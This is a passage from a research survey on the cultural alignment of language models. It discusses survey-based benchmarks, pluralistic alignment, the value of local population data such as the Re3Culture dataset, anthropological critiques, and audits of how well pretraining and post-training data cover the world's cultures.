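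Another reply is that the order of models can stay stable even when their scores change. Didenko and colleagues built a benchmark that gave twenty models short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, one at each end of an axis of the cultural map. They varied the topic and the role the model had to play, and for eleven of the models they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the amount of randomness in the output. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. This stability helps show which of two models is more secular, but it is less helpful for measuring cultural alignment, because the distance between a model and a country such as Jordan depends on the model's score.

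Some researchers want to move away from questionnaires. Rystrøm and colleagues told models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then counted the imagined opinions for and against. This is closer to normal text and gives a spread of answers, but the models' results still varied much more between attempts than repeated samples of real respondents did. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) mentions a more radical proposal, which treats cultural alignment as an interactive process between user and model rather than something a fixed dataset can contain. That may describe good conduct better, but it would make models much harder to compare.

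Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are invalid in principle. Small differences between models mean little unless they persist when the wording, option order and response scale change, but large gaps are more trustworthy. For example, 17% of Indians call military rule very bad, while Sarvam-M gives that answer a probability of 98%. Option order is unlikely to explain this gap, particularly since the researchers had already averaged over the orders.

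### Whether a model should match majority opinion

The military-rule question also gives a reason to doubt the goal of cultural alignment. In the survey, 53% of Indian respondents, and 65% of those who gave an answer, called military rule somewhat or very good. By the measures above, Sarvam-M would become better aligned with India if its answers favored military rule more, but many people who want models to respect Indian culture would not want that change.

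*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can represent the views of people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

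If a user in Pune asks whether the army should run the country, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain why some people hope for order and efficiency under the army and why others fear losing elections and civil liberties. A steerably pluralistic model could argue either side, or speak as a retired officer or a trade unionist, if the user asked. A distributionally pluralistic model would tell 30% of users that military rule is very good, tell 17% that it is very bad, and refuse to answer 19%.

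Distributional pluralism makes no sense as a way of advising people, because each user would get one randomly chosen opinion. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, such as when a researcher wants to try out a survey. They also warn that such a model will repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. Yet CAD, nCAD and the other opinion scores all test distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes survey benchmarks the same way, but treats cultural alignment itself as a use of steerable pluralism. Researchers often measure distributional pluralism when they want steerable pluralism.

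Overton pluralism suits the user in Pune better, and developers can train models for it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to teach even a small model to give several perspectives in one response. Developers must still decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues say an answer can qualify if significant parts of the population would agree with it, although a developer may add restrictions such as safety rules. Approval of military rule easily meets the population criterion in India. A model may present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one if the criteria are too broad, but if they are too narrow, developers are again using their own opinions to define what is reasonable.

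Distinguishing between describing a view and endorsing it removes much of the discomfort. The question "What do Indians think of military rule?" has a factual answer, and a model that says "almost everyone opposes it" is wrong. "Is military rule a good idea?" calls for a judgment. A model could serve Indian users well by answering the first question with the survey results and the second with a defense of elections. But the opinion tests include only the second kind of question, so this model would get the same −0.68 as one that could not describe Indian opinion at all. Telling a model to answer as an average person in India is closer to asking for a description, and developers could report the two results separately.

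The separation is not always possible. A model that helps a woman reply to her mother-in-law has to choose a tone, and that tone implies a view of how a daughter-in-law should treat her mother-in-law. The model has to act on somebody's norms, and local ones seem a better default than American ones. If she wants to break with the local norms, she can tell the model, which is a reason to keep it steerable.

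A model can match national survey results closely and still misrepresent minorities. If a religious group makes up 2% of a country, a model could misrepresent every one of its members and still be within two percentage points of the national result on every answer. In Asia, Shankar and colleagues found that the models they tested matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, particularly those of minorities. In tests for bias, the models also rated negative statements about Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. Matching national opinion more closely would not necessarily help, because on some questions the problem is the majority's opinion of the minority. Developers would have to measure groups separately, which requires enough respondents from each.

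Human rights give a more general reason not to follow majority opinion everywhere. Under Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a government's authority rests on the will of the people, expressed in periodic and genuine elections. Military rule without elections is incompatible with this article, however popular. India voted for the declaration in 1948, which weakens the objection that applying it there replaces American opinion with another foreign standard. The objection has more force where a government or a community rejects the right in question.

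A reasonable compromise is to let local judgments decide within limits that protect other people's rights. Sorensen and colleagues consider something similar, restricting distributional pluralism to a window of reasonable answers. The limits cannot come from the local survey alone, because they must sometimes overrule it. This weakens the premise that alignment simply means matching a population, but the premise still holds for most practical purposes. Customs for passing the salt, addressing an uncle or mourning a grandmother rarely threaten anyone's rights, so the people concerned seem the right judges of them.

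A last worry is that a state may decide what the local values are. Didenko and colleagues observe that state-funded national models and new regulations increasingly require developers to adapt models to local cultural norms. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of services to the Chinese public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Providers must also keep their models from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A model can satisfy these rules without matching the values Chinese citizens report in surveys, and its developer can still call it aligned with Chinese values.

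Survey answers from a representative sample offer some protection because researchers can compare them with the official values. This protection is weakest where people need it most, because a government that prescribes values for chatbots can also restrict what pollsters ask, and respondents who fear the consequences may give the official answer or none at all.

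## What counts as data from a local population

Local population data can include survey answers, arguments on forums, guides people write to their own customs, their ratings of chatbot responses, and their requests to chatbots for advice. A developer learns different things from each kind, and a large amount of one does not make up for a lack of another.

### Six kinds of data

Everyday native text is what people write for one another, such as news, recipes, forum posts and video comments. It is the only kind of local data available in the quantities that pretraining requires. It shows how people talk and much of what they do, including things no researcher would think to ask about. But writers seldom state their age, religion or home town, and people who post a lot are not typical of the population. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*,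 AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 prominent tests of how models handle culture and judged that nearly all of them inherited the bias of platforms such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban.

Experts record facts about a culture in encyclopedias, etiquette guides and ethnographies. A reader can quickly learn from a good guide who sits where at a Korean dinner, but usually not how many people follow the rule. Public documents have the same weakness. CIVICS, for example, collects 699 statements on subjects such as immigration and surrogacy from documents in nine national contexts. It shows which positions people defend in public, but not how common those positions are.

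Value surveys are one source of data from local populations. The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which uses these answers to seed generated training data, the national samples typically have at least 1,200 respondents. But most of the questions are general. Their format also does not suit preference tuning, according to *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), because respondents mark a point on a scale instead of ranking responses.

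Preference data has the right format, but a person's choice between responses does not show why she made it. She may prefer a response because she agrees with how it describes marriage, or because it is shorter.

Records of chatbot conversations show which problems people ask for help with. WildChat's users let researchers record about a million conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, and the records include each user's rough location. LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size but doesn't include the user's country. A user who asks for help declining a blind date her parents arranged reveals a dilemma, but the answer may not reflect her preferences, because a model wrote it.

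Situated judgments with reasons take the most work to collect. For each one, a member of the culture considers a concrete problem, says what one should do and explains why.

### Checking for quality

Advocates of local data ask for "high-quality" data that reflects people's "lived realities". Neither phrase is much use without a way to check whether a dataset fits it. Engineers often call text high-quality when it is free of spam, duplicates and garbled sentences, but a flawless Hindi translation of an American advice column would pass that test while still describing American life.

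A better check starts with who produced the data. A developer should be able to show that the contributors belong to the population and which parts of it they come from. She should then ask what situations the data is about. "Lived realities" can reasonably mean situations that members of the culture say they actually face. Finally, she should look for reasons, because a model that has only seen verdicts has little to go on when a new case comes up. The six kinds of data compare roughly as follows:

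| Kind of data | Do we know who produced it? | Is it about concrete situations? | Does it include reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday native text | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |
| Facts written by experts | Usually, but they are few | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Value surveys | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Preference data | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the request | Rarely |
| Situated judgments with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
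| Conversation records | Country at best | Often | Sometimes |

Data can be useful without passing every check. A quiz about festival food or a poll on how many Indians favour military rule can leave out people's reasons for their answers. Reasons matter most for advice. In one pair of answers that Yao and colleagues collected, two Singaporeans both said that neighbours should not press people to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One prioritised educating people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other prioritised freedom of choice. They would probably disagree about a publicity campaign on saving electricity, but nobody could predict that from their verdicts alone.

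### How Re3Culture was built

Yao and colleagues tried to meet all three requirements in Re3Culture, the October 2026 dataset for their study of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They first considered recruiting through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, but it had only dozens of people in China and in Singapore. Local annotation companies recruited the participants instead, and the total cost per person ranged from $15 an hour in China to $28.50 an hour in Japan and Singapore.

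The screening covered nationality, ethnicity, residence and its length, main language, family background and the culture that candidates identified with. Candidates qualified if their answers together showed a lasting connection to the country; nationality alone was not enough. They also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded many older and rural people. The team then selected for variety in age, gender and a characteristic suited to each country: region in China, metropolitan or other residence in Japan and South Korea, and ethnic group in Singapore. The researchers aimed to cover the main groups and do not claim that their samples match the national populations. They report more than 700 participants, but their tables list 924, including 342 in Singapore.

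The questions came from chatbot conversations, social media, existing research datasets and machine-written dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 removed questions that called for facts instead of a judgment, and searched the web to check that people discuss such problems. Other filters kept a question only if models playing members of different cultures answered it differently. Participants then chose from the remaining questions. They could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, for distinctiveness and for realism.

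The role-playing filter is a weakness. If models have not learned that two cultures differ on some matter, they will give similar answers for both, and the filter will remove the question before any participant sees it. The dataset may therefore omit some of the situations that models have learned least about.

For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a menu of up to 12, such as "protecting people's dignity and saving face", added their own if they wished, and ranked their choices. They then wrote a response and listed behaviour to avoid. They did this twice, once for what their community expects and once for what they believe themselves. This produced 6,402 situated records on about 4,200 questions and more than 21,000 general principles of behaviour. Models had generated the values on the menus, so the participants' reasons are partly in the models' words.

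### What Re3Culture shows about different kinds of data

Participants also completed a questionnaire of 21 items on Schwartz's ten basic values. Yao and colleagues averaged each person's scores for each value and subtracted that person's overall mean, which leaves only the relative priorities. The distance between two groups G and H is then the average gap between their mean scores:

D(G, H) = (1/10) Σ |m(G, j) − m(H, j)|

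where m(G, j) is the mean score of group G on value j, and the sum runs over the ten values. On answers scored from 0 to 5, the distance between demographic groups within a culture averaged 0.306 and the distance between cultures 0.354. A developer who surveys only young people in Seoul may therefore misjudge South Korea almost as badly as one who surveys another country.

The two figures are probably further apart than they look. Small groups differ partly by chance, and splitting the 186 South Korean participants into six age groups would leave about 31 in each. All four cultures are also in Asia, and three of them share a Confucian history. Adding Brazil or Nigeria would probably raise the second figure.

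Participants from other cultures were also a poor substitute, matching a culture's full sample less closely than random subsets of its own participants did. This comparison slightly favors the random subsets, because everyone in them is also in the full sample. Demographic subgroups have the same advantage but still matched the full sample less closely than random subsets did.

To measure how well the questionnaire predicted priorities in concrete situations, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the values participants had chosen for each question into Schwartz's ten. They then checked whether each participant's questionnaire put those values in the same order. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the failure to predict the order must come from the method, since the questionnaire has only about two items per value and the model will have sorted some values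 wrongly. Such errors push the result towards 50%.

Whether conformity or self-direction ranked higher, for example, depended on the topic. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave more weight to conformity (0.201 of the total) than to self-direction (0.153). On personal life choices, they gave 0.361 to self-direction and 0.115 to conformity. The values offered differed from question to question, which may account for part of the change. Still, someone could plausibly want people to obey the law and also want to choose her own career.

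Yao and colleagues studied what preference data reveals using PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people talked to several models, rated the responses and explained their ratings. They took 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects, where agreement with the response should matter most, and used GPT-5.4 to sort the participants' explanations. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the participant's values or cultural perspective, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accurate or informative content. The share that mentioned values was still only 10.4% where the competing responses differed most in the values they expressed.

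These figures cover only the reasons people gave. Someone may call a response helpful without noticing that she likes it because it takes her side. A developer who trains on such choices also cannot tell which of them express a value.

Written reasons are more informative, though knowing which values a person considered relevant seems to matter more than knowing their order. A model judged 95.3% of Re3Culture's responses consistent with the values the participants had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the model still judged 84.5% consistent.

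Models simulating members of the four cultures were poor substitutes for human participants. Their answers varied less between demographic profiles than those of real groups did, and in nearly all the cultures they resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. The simulations used little randomness and only one answer per profile, which may explain some of the uniformity but is unlikely to explain the closer resemblance to younger adults. These results do not settle whether developers can train on such generated data.

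### Hard cases

A woman who left Seoul for Los Angeles in 1985 might speak Korean at home and have firm views on what children owe their parents, but she may be describing the Korea of her youth. Re3Culture's screening would probably exclude her because of where she has lived since. Her answers are good data on Korean Americans but doubtful data on South Korea today, so whether they count depends on which population the developer has in mind. Developers often leave this vague. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Yao and colleagues labelled the participants' questions mainly by country of residence, and labelling by birthplace would have assigned some questions to a different culture.

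A traveller's description of a country is not local data, even if it is accurate. Any quotations from her hosts are local, but she chose them. On social media, it is often impossible to tell a traveller from a local. CultureBank, for example, holds 22,990 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit, and a post about Japanese manners could come from a resident of Osaka or a tourist who spent two weeks there.

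A Hindi novel is native data. Its English translation no longer shows how Hindi speakers write, but the story still comes from a member of the culture and is full of concrete situations and motives. An American novel translated into Hindi has local language and foreign content, so a developer who selects Hindi text by language alone will keep it and discard the translated Hindi novel. Even the Hindi novel is a poor guide to how many people share its characters' views, since novelists often write about people who break social rules.

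The hardest case is a respondent who reports what "people here" think. Suppose a man in a small town says that people there expect a daughter to live at home until she marries. He belongs to the population and knows the town, but he is describing his neighbours' views and may not share them.

### Personal and perceived-community values

Personal values are the ones respondents hold themselves, and they can differ from perceived-community values, which respondents believe their community expects of them. When considering whether people should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight, one participant in Singapore ranked "showing modesty and restraint in public" first for the community. The same participant's personal answer put rewarding competence and achievement first and didn't include modesty. If most Singaporeans privately felt the same way, a model trained on reports about the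 community would recommend a modesty that few of them want.

Yao and colleagues point out that reports about the community are an efficient way to collect widely recognised norms but may repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people believe. Similarly, in nearly every culture, the simulated respondents were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what the participants valued themselves. One explanation is that models learn from text how a culture is seen, including by its own members.

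Re3Culture is a less reliable guide to how often the two perspectives differ. Its reviewers had to return work for revision if more than 80% of a participant's personal answers closely resembled their community answers. The rule was presumably meant to catch people who copied their first answer into the second box, but it also penalised people who agreed with their community, so the situated answers probably exaggerate the gap. The two perspectives also differed in the questionnaires, which had no such rule.

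Developers need data on both people's own values and what others expect of them, for different purposes. To estimate how Koreans would vote on a new inheritance law, a model needs data on their personal values. A model that helps a woman write to her mother-in-law also needs data on which customs the family expects her to follow, even if everyone in it privately finds them tiresome. Data is of limited use for either purpose if it does not record which question people were answering.

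### The objection from anthropology

Some critics doubt that collecting more data of any kind will produce cultural alignment. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object that developers treat culture as the sum of many data points. Because the developers never define a culturally aligned response, the model's training data determines what counts as one by default.

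The critics draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who took the term "thick description" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid. A thin description records the movement, while a thick one explains that someone was winking at a friend or making fun of another person's wink. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells Geertz's best-known example, the Balinese cockfight. Men would bet a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was plainly weaker. An observer who inferred their values from their bets would conclude that they were reckless or bad at arithmetic. Geertz argued that they were showing loyalty to their allies and protecting their standing.

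In the tests they reviewed, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that researchers often equated a country with a culture, relied on a few annotators to represent everyone, and took the majority answer as correct. One test put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Anthropologists regard disagreement as a normal part of any culture, so a dataset that keeps only the most common answer leaves out part of the culture.

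AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that social scientists help lead every stage of the work, that community members help define the categories, and that datasets preserve disagreements and the reasons behind them. Orlowski and colleagues propose "thick outputs", responses that take account of unstated matters such as rank and respect. They set three conditions: the model must represent a clearly limited cultural context, it must be able to produce such responses, and each response must fit what the user's request implies. They conclude that alignment is meaningful only in individual interactions and is not a general property of a model.

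Even if cultural alignment shows only in individual conversations, researchers can collect many of these conversations and ask local people to judge them. Patients can likewise say which doctors are tactful, although tact shows only in individual consultations. Orlowski and colleagues recommend a similar evaluation, which includes feedback from users of different backgrounds and the study of real conversations.

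The objection also applies more strongly to survey scores than to data in general. A thick description is a text, and language models learn from text. If a Balinese writer explained the cockfight as well as Geertz did, the essay would be excellent local population data. Researchers who compare cultures also need thin data for some purposes. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) describes how these researchers convert ethnographies into structured records to test general hypotheses. The work is slow and expensive, and human coders agree only moderately, so the records evidently involve a good deal of interpretation.

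Collecting people's judgments about specific situations, along with their reasons, meets part of the objection. Re3Culture's participants chose situations they considered important and explained their answers, and the dataset keeps each person's answers separate, which preserves disagreements. But it still has other faults that the critics describe. It groups people by country, with 210 participants representing all of China, and reviewers could send back an answer about community norms if it reflected only a very small minority's view.

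A more basic difficulty is that people cannot always state their reasons. Orlowski and colleagues note that people know their own culture largely by instinct and struggle to put it into words. A Balinese gambler asked on a form why he bet on a particular bird might well write that he liked it. Geertz could find another explanation because he watched who bet with whom, which a written answer to an imaginary situation does not record.

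Anthropologists usually spend one to three years in the field to learn such things, which Schmer-Galunder concedes is impractical for AI. She also admits that her discipline developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial governments and often imposed its own categories on the people it studied. Having an anthropologist on the team therefore does not guarantee that a community will recognise itself in the data. Group discussion is a more practical way to get beyond first answers. For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues held workshops in South Asia where people interpreted AI-generated images of their own cultures, and used what they learned to develop measures with the communities. Developers could do the same with written advice, for example by asking a group of parents in Jakarta what is wrong with a chatbot's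 letter to a teacher.

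## How well existing training data covers the world's cultures

The argument for local data assumes that today's training data contains too few judgments from members of most cultures, either because those judgments are missing or because other material outnumbers them. Several research groups have audited public datasets that many developers use, and their results help show which is true.

### Cultural content at each stage of training

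For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The labels recorded whether an item had cultural content and, if so, what kind: facts about a culture, values and opinions, behaviour in a social situation, stereotypes, or only a general cultural reference. The share of items with any cultural content was far lower in the standard post-training datasets than in the web pages used for pretraining.

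| Dataset | Use | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning of Olmo 3 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by a multilingual community | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference tuning, with participants from many countries | 50% |
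| ShareLM | Record of real chatbot conversations | 24% |

Much of the fall in cultural share comes from mathematics and programming, which make up half of the labelled part of Dolci Instruct and almost none of CulturaX. If every subject had kept its cultural share from pretraining, the change in subjects would still have cut the overall share from 65% to about 35%. The mix of subjects also explains why UltraFeedback has a larger cultural share than Dolci Instruct overall but a smaller one in seven of the eleven subjects. Only 9% of UltraFeedback is mathematics or programming. Without those two subjects, the shares would be about 20% for UltraFeedback and 21% for Dolci Instruct.

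The rest of the decline occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci Instruct. Some of this must come from the method, because the researchers labelled the whole of each web page but only the request in the later data. A long page about a town is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question is. The pretraining sample was also not typical of the web, because it had about the same number of pages in every language other than English, and English made up only about 12% of the total.

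Real conversations are a better standard for post-training data than web pages. In ShareLM, a dataset of real conversations, 24% of the items had cultural content, twice the share in the instruction dataset Dolci Instruct. This gap is much smaller than the one between web pages and instruction data. The ShareLM figure may understate the need, since people might ask chatbots about their own culture more often if the answers were better.

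The labels are also broad. A request to add up the cost of a wedding in India counted as cultural, as did 95% of translation tasks. Most of the cultural items were facts or general references, so the shares are weak evidence about values. Native speakers of six languages checked a sample of requests and often disagreed about the cultural labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement among the three people labelling each request ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. They chose among several kinds of cultural content, so they may have agreed more often on whether a request had any. Even a good deal of such disagreement would not explain the difference between 65% and 0.8%, but it might explain the one between 12% and 18%.

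Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much cultural data a model needs, so a low percentage does not prove that there is too little. In Dolci Instruct, 12% of the labelled items is still more than 180,000 requests.

### Two training experiments

The same researchers tested whether giving cultural data more prominence in training would help a model handle culture better. They took 50,000 English requests from Dolci Instruct, translated them into 66 other languages, and used the result to train Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model.

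In one experiment, an instruction-tuned version of Tiny Aya was trained further on only the cultural examples, about 15% of the total. Accuracy on questions about social norms rose by 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on everyday knowledge fell by 0.8 points and on mathematics by 5.0, probably because the model lost some of what it had learned from the other examples.

In the other experiment, they started with a version of the model from before instruction tuning and kept all the examples. They annotated the requests and responses with the subject, task, kind of cultural content and country, and removed many of these notes at random so that the model would learn to do without them. Compared with the same training without notes, accuracy on social norms rose from 65.4% to 73.4%, everyday knowledge fell by 1.0 point, and mathematics did not change.

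The 8-point gain is fragile. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the one trained with notes scored 64.7% on social norms, while the one trained without them scored 68.6%. Each figure also comes from a single run.

Even at face value, the gain fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. A note that an example concerns Korean etiquette adds no information about that etiquette, so the model must have made better use of material it already had. Neither experiment tested data from local populations, because most of the examples were translations of English requests.

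### What the web holds for each region

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the web text of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public pretraining collections that together contain 30.9 billion documents. They assigned each document to a country using clues in its web address, such as a ".fr" ending or "/uk/". They then estimated how the text from each of 19 world regions divides among 14 cultural topics, including norms and morals, dialects, and relationships.

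No region is missing from the data, since all 266 combinations of region and topic had at least 50 documents. However, 50 documents is very few for a region with millions of inhabitants, and the amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between regions. Only 26% of the documents could be assigned to a country.

The topic labels are even less reliable, matching human judgment on only 22% of the topics on which two annotators agreed. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore reassigned topics at random 1,000 times, using that error rate, and no combination fell below 50 documents in any run. This result offers limited reassurance, because random reassignment spreads documents across all the topics and so tends to fill any gaps.

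Gaps do appear when the audit separates the languages within each country. About 10% of the combinations of topic, language and country had fewer than 50 documents when the researchers spread every document over all 14 topics. When they counted each cluster of similar documents under a single topic, the proportion rose to just over half. Many of these combinations matter little because few people in the country speak the language, but others matter a great deal. The researchers could trace only 546 documents in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, to that country, compared with 1.33 billion English documents traced to the United Kingdom.

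Documents from a region's websites may also have been written by people who live elsewhere. An earlier version of the audit used only about a fiftieth of the English text and found too little text on every topic for the Caribbean. The gap closed when the researchers added the rest of the English text. Main languages other than English supply only about 5% of the text from the Caribbean and from Middle Africa. Plenty of the Caribbean's English text will have been written by residents, because English is the official language of Jamaica and several other islands. English text from Middle Africa is less likely to be local, because most countries there use French, Portuguese or Spanish as an official language.

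Some of the text in local languages is not native. In a third of the language–country pairs, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 pairs, all of them did, and that website was typically a multilingual portal or a bulk publisher of machine translations. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, also reports poor machine translations on some of the most common websites in the model's raw data. Document counts therefore overstate how much native text there is.

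Developers also filter web text before training, and the filters can remove more of the text by or about some groups than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on English sentences. A list of sexual words that developers have used to clean well-known training sets flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a trained classifier flagged 8.1%. These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and the analysis included any region with at least 50 such sentences, so they do not mean that nearly all text about Central America disappears. Two people reviewed a sample and would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. Quality filters can have a similar effect. A common type, described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language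 Models*, keeps text that resembles the material it was built from, which puts unfamiliar ways of writing at a disadvantage.

Documents from large regions are thus outnumbered rather than missing, while many small language communities have almost no data in their own language. But these audits count documents, and even a region with millions of them may have few in which ordinary people say what they think about divorce or military rule.

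### Tracing output to pretraining text

If the imbalance matters, models should do worse on cultures with less text. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey as a citizen of a given country, in one of its languages. Across 21 combinations of country and language, the language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's accuracy and 44% of the variation in that of GPT-4o, a newer model.

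The number of websites in a language may not explain the correlation, because countries whose languages have many websites also tend to be richer and culturally closer to the United States. GPT-4o's lower correlation suggests that developers can weaken the link without waiting for more websites to appear. However, the correlation is lower partly because GPT-4o did worse in some widely used languages, which doesn't benefit speakers of any language.

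Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) examined the connection more directly in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They chose OLMo-7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, because anyone can search its pretraining text. For each of 110 cultures, the model completed sentences 300 times about what a neighbour of that nationality probably eats for dinner or is wearing. The researchers then looked up every dish and garment it named in the pretraining text.

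Take the kimono. A document counts as evidence that links kimonos with Japan if it mentions both near each other and is largely about Japan. To test the second condition, the researchers counted the mentions of Japan (n) and of all other cultures together (m), and calculated

s = log₂(n / m)

If s is 0 or more, the document mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. If s is between −1 and 0, the document counts only if "kimono" and "Japan" appear within two sentences of each other. Japan's score is the number of documents that count, divided by the number that mention kimonos. The researchers calculated the same score for every other culture for which the model had named a kimono. If Japan's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they concluded that the model had memorised the link between kimonos and Japan from its training text.

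The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more training documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised at least one dish for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. For the rest, it often substituted items from other cultures, for instance by describing Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos. The substituted items mostly came from cultures that the training text mentions often and were assigned to cultures it mentions rarely.

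Generic answers were much more common than borrowed ones. Items that the model named for at least half of all cultures, such as jeans or chicken, made up 91% of its answers about clothing and 79% of those about food. These answers may still be correct, since a Korean neighbour is more likely to be wearing jeans than traditional dress. The method can also misclassify correct answers as borrowed, as it did with biryani, which it assigned to India and so counted as borrowed when the model named it for Pakistanis, who also eat it.

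OLMo-7B is small and old by current standards, but using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) found that a large model named almost only non-Haitian things for several kinds of prompt, while a medium-sized one did better.

Including text in the pretraining data does not guarantee that a model can use it. The models tested in *SDUs DAISY* (2026) did poorly on questions about Danish culture drawn from Wikipedia, even though their training data very likely included the Danish Wikipedia. In *WikiOriginQA* (2026), models did better on local knowledge that also had an English article or had spread into English. *WikiOriginQA* notes that topics with English articles may simply be easier. But if the English text itself makes the difference, models are largely unable to use facts that appear in their training data only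 in Danish.

### What web text leaves out

Audits of web text cover only what people have put online. People who do not use the internet appear in that text only through what others write about them. They are likely to be older, poorer and more rural than people who write online, so collecting more pages from the same country may not bring a model closer to their views.

Even a large population can leave little text in its own language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) gives the example of Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but barely appears on the platforms that supply most training data. Many Javanese people write in Indonesian online, so their opinions may be in the data. Anything they express only in Javanese, such as the way they speak to their grandparents, is more likely to be missing.

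Oral traditions enter training data only if somebody transcribes them. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, had models produce stories in three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. He measured how closely each story resembled authentic texts from its own tradition, compared with texts from the other two. Stories prompted in a regional language were up to 27 percentage points less faithful than those prompted in English. The automatic similarity measure may work less well in those languages, which could explain part of the drop. Because the test needed authentic texts, it could include only traditions that someone had already written down.

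Knowledge that locals take for granted is harder still to find in text. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) lists some of what a person must know to get by in a culture, including how close to stand, how much eye contact to make, and which public rules people really follow. Locals seldom write about such things because everyone around them already knows them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between knowledge people acquire through their bodies and knowledge they acquire by living in a society. The paper argues that language models have clearly picked up some of this tacit knowledge, since they could not understand ordinary language without it.

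Models can learn norms that nobody has spelled out for them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predicted how appropriate people would consider everyday behaviour more accurately than most individuals did. But that test covered the United States, where people produce an enormous amount of text that models can infer norms from.

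The results are much worse across countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against a survey in which more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations each. The models had to estimate the average ratings in each society. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between estimated and real ratings.

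The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. One possible reason is that people write about how countries differ on kissing in public but hardly ever about where one may read a newspaper. But Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Prompts in local languages helped a little, though even in Arabic none of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. The people surveyed could easily rate these behaviours, although few would have thought to write about them.

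## Why training in the local language has not been enough

Many developers have responded to these gaps by building regional models, which serve one country or language community. Most take an existing model, train it further on text in the local language and then teach it to follow instructions in that language. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this training brings a model closer to the people it serves or only makes it better at their language.

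### Six Indian models and six global ones

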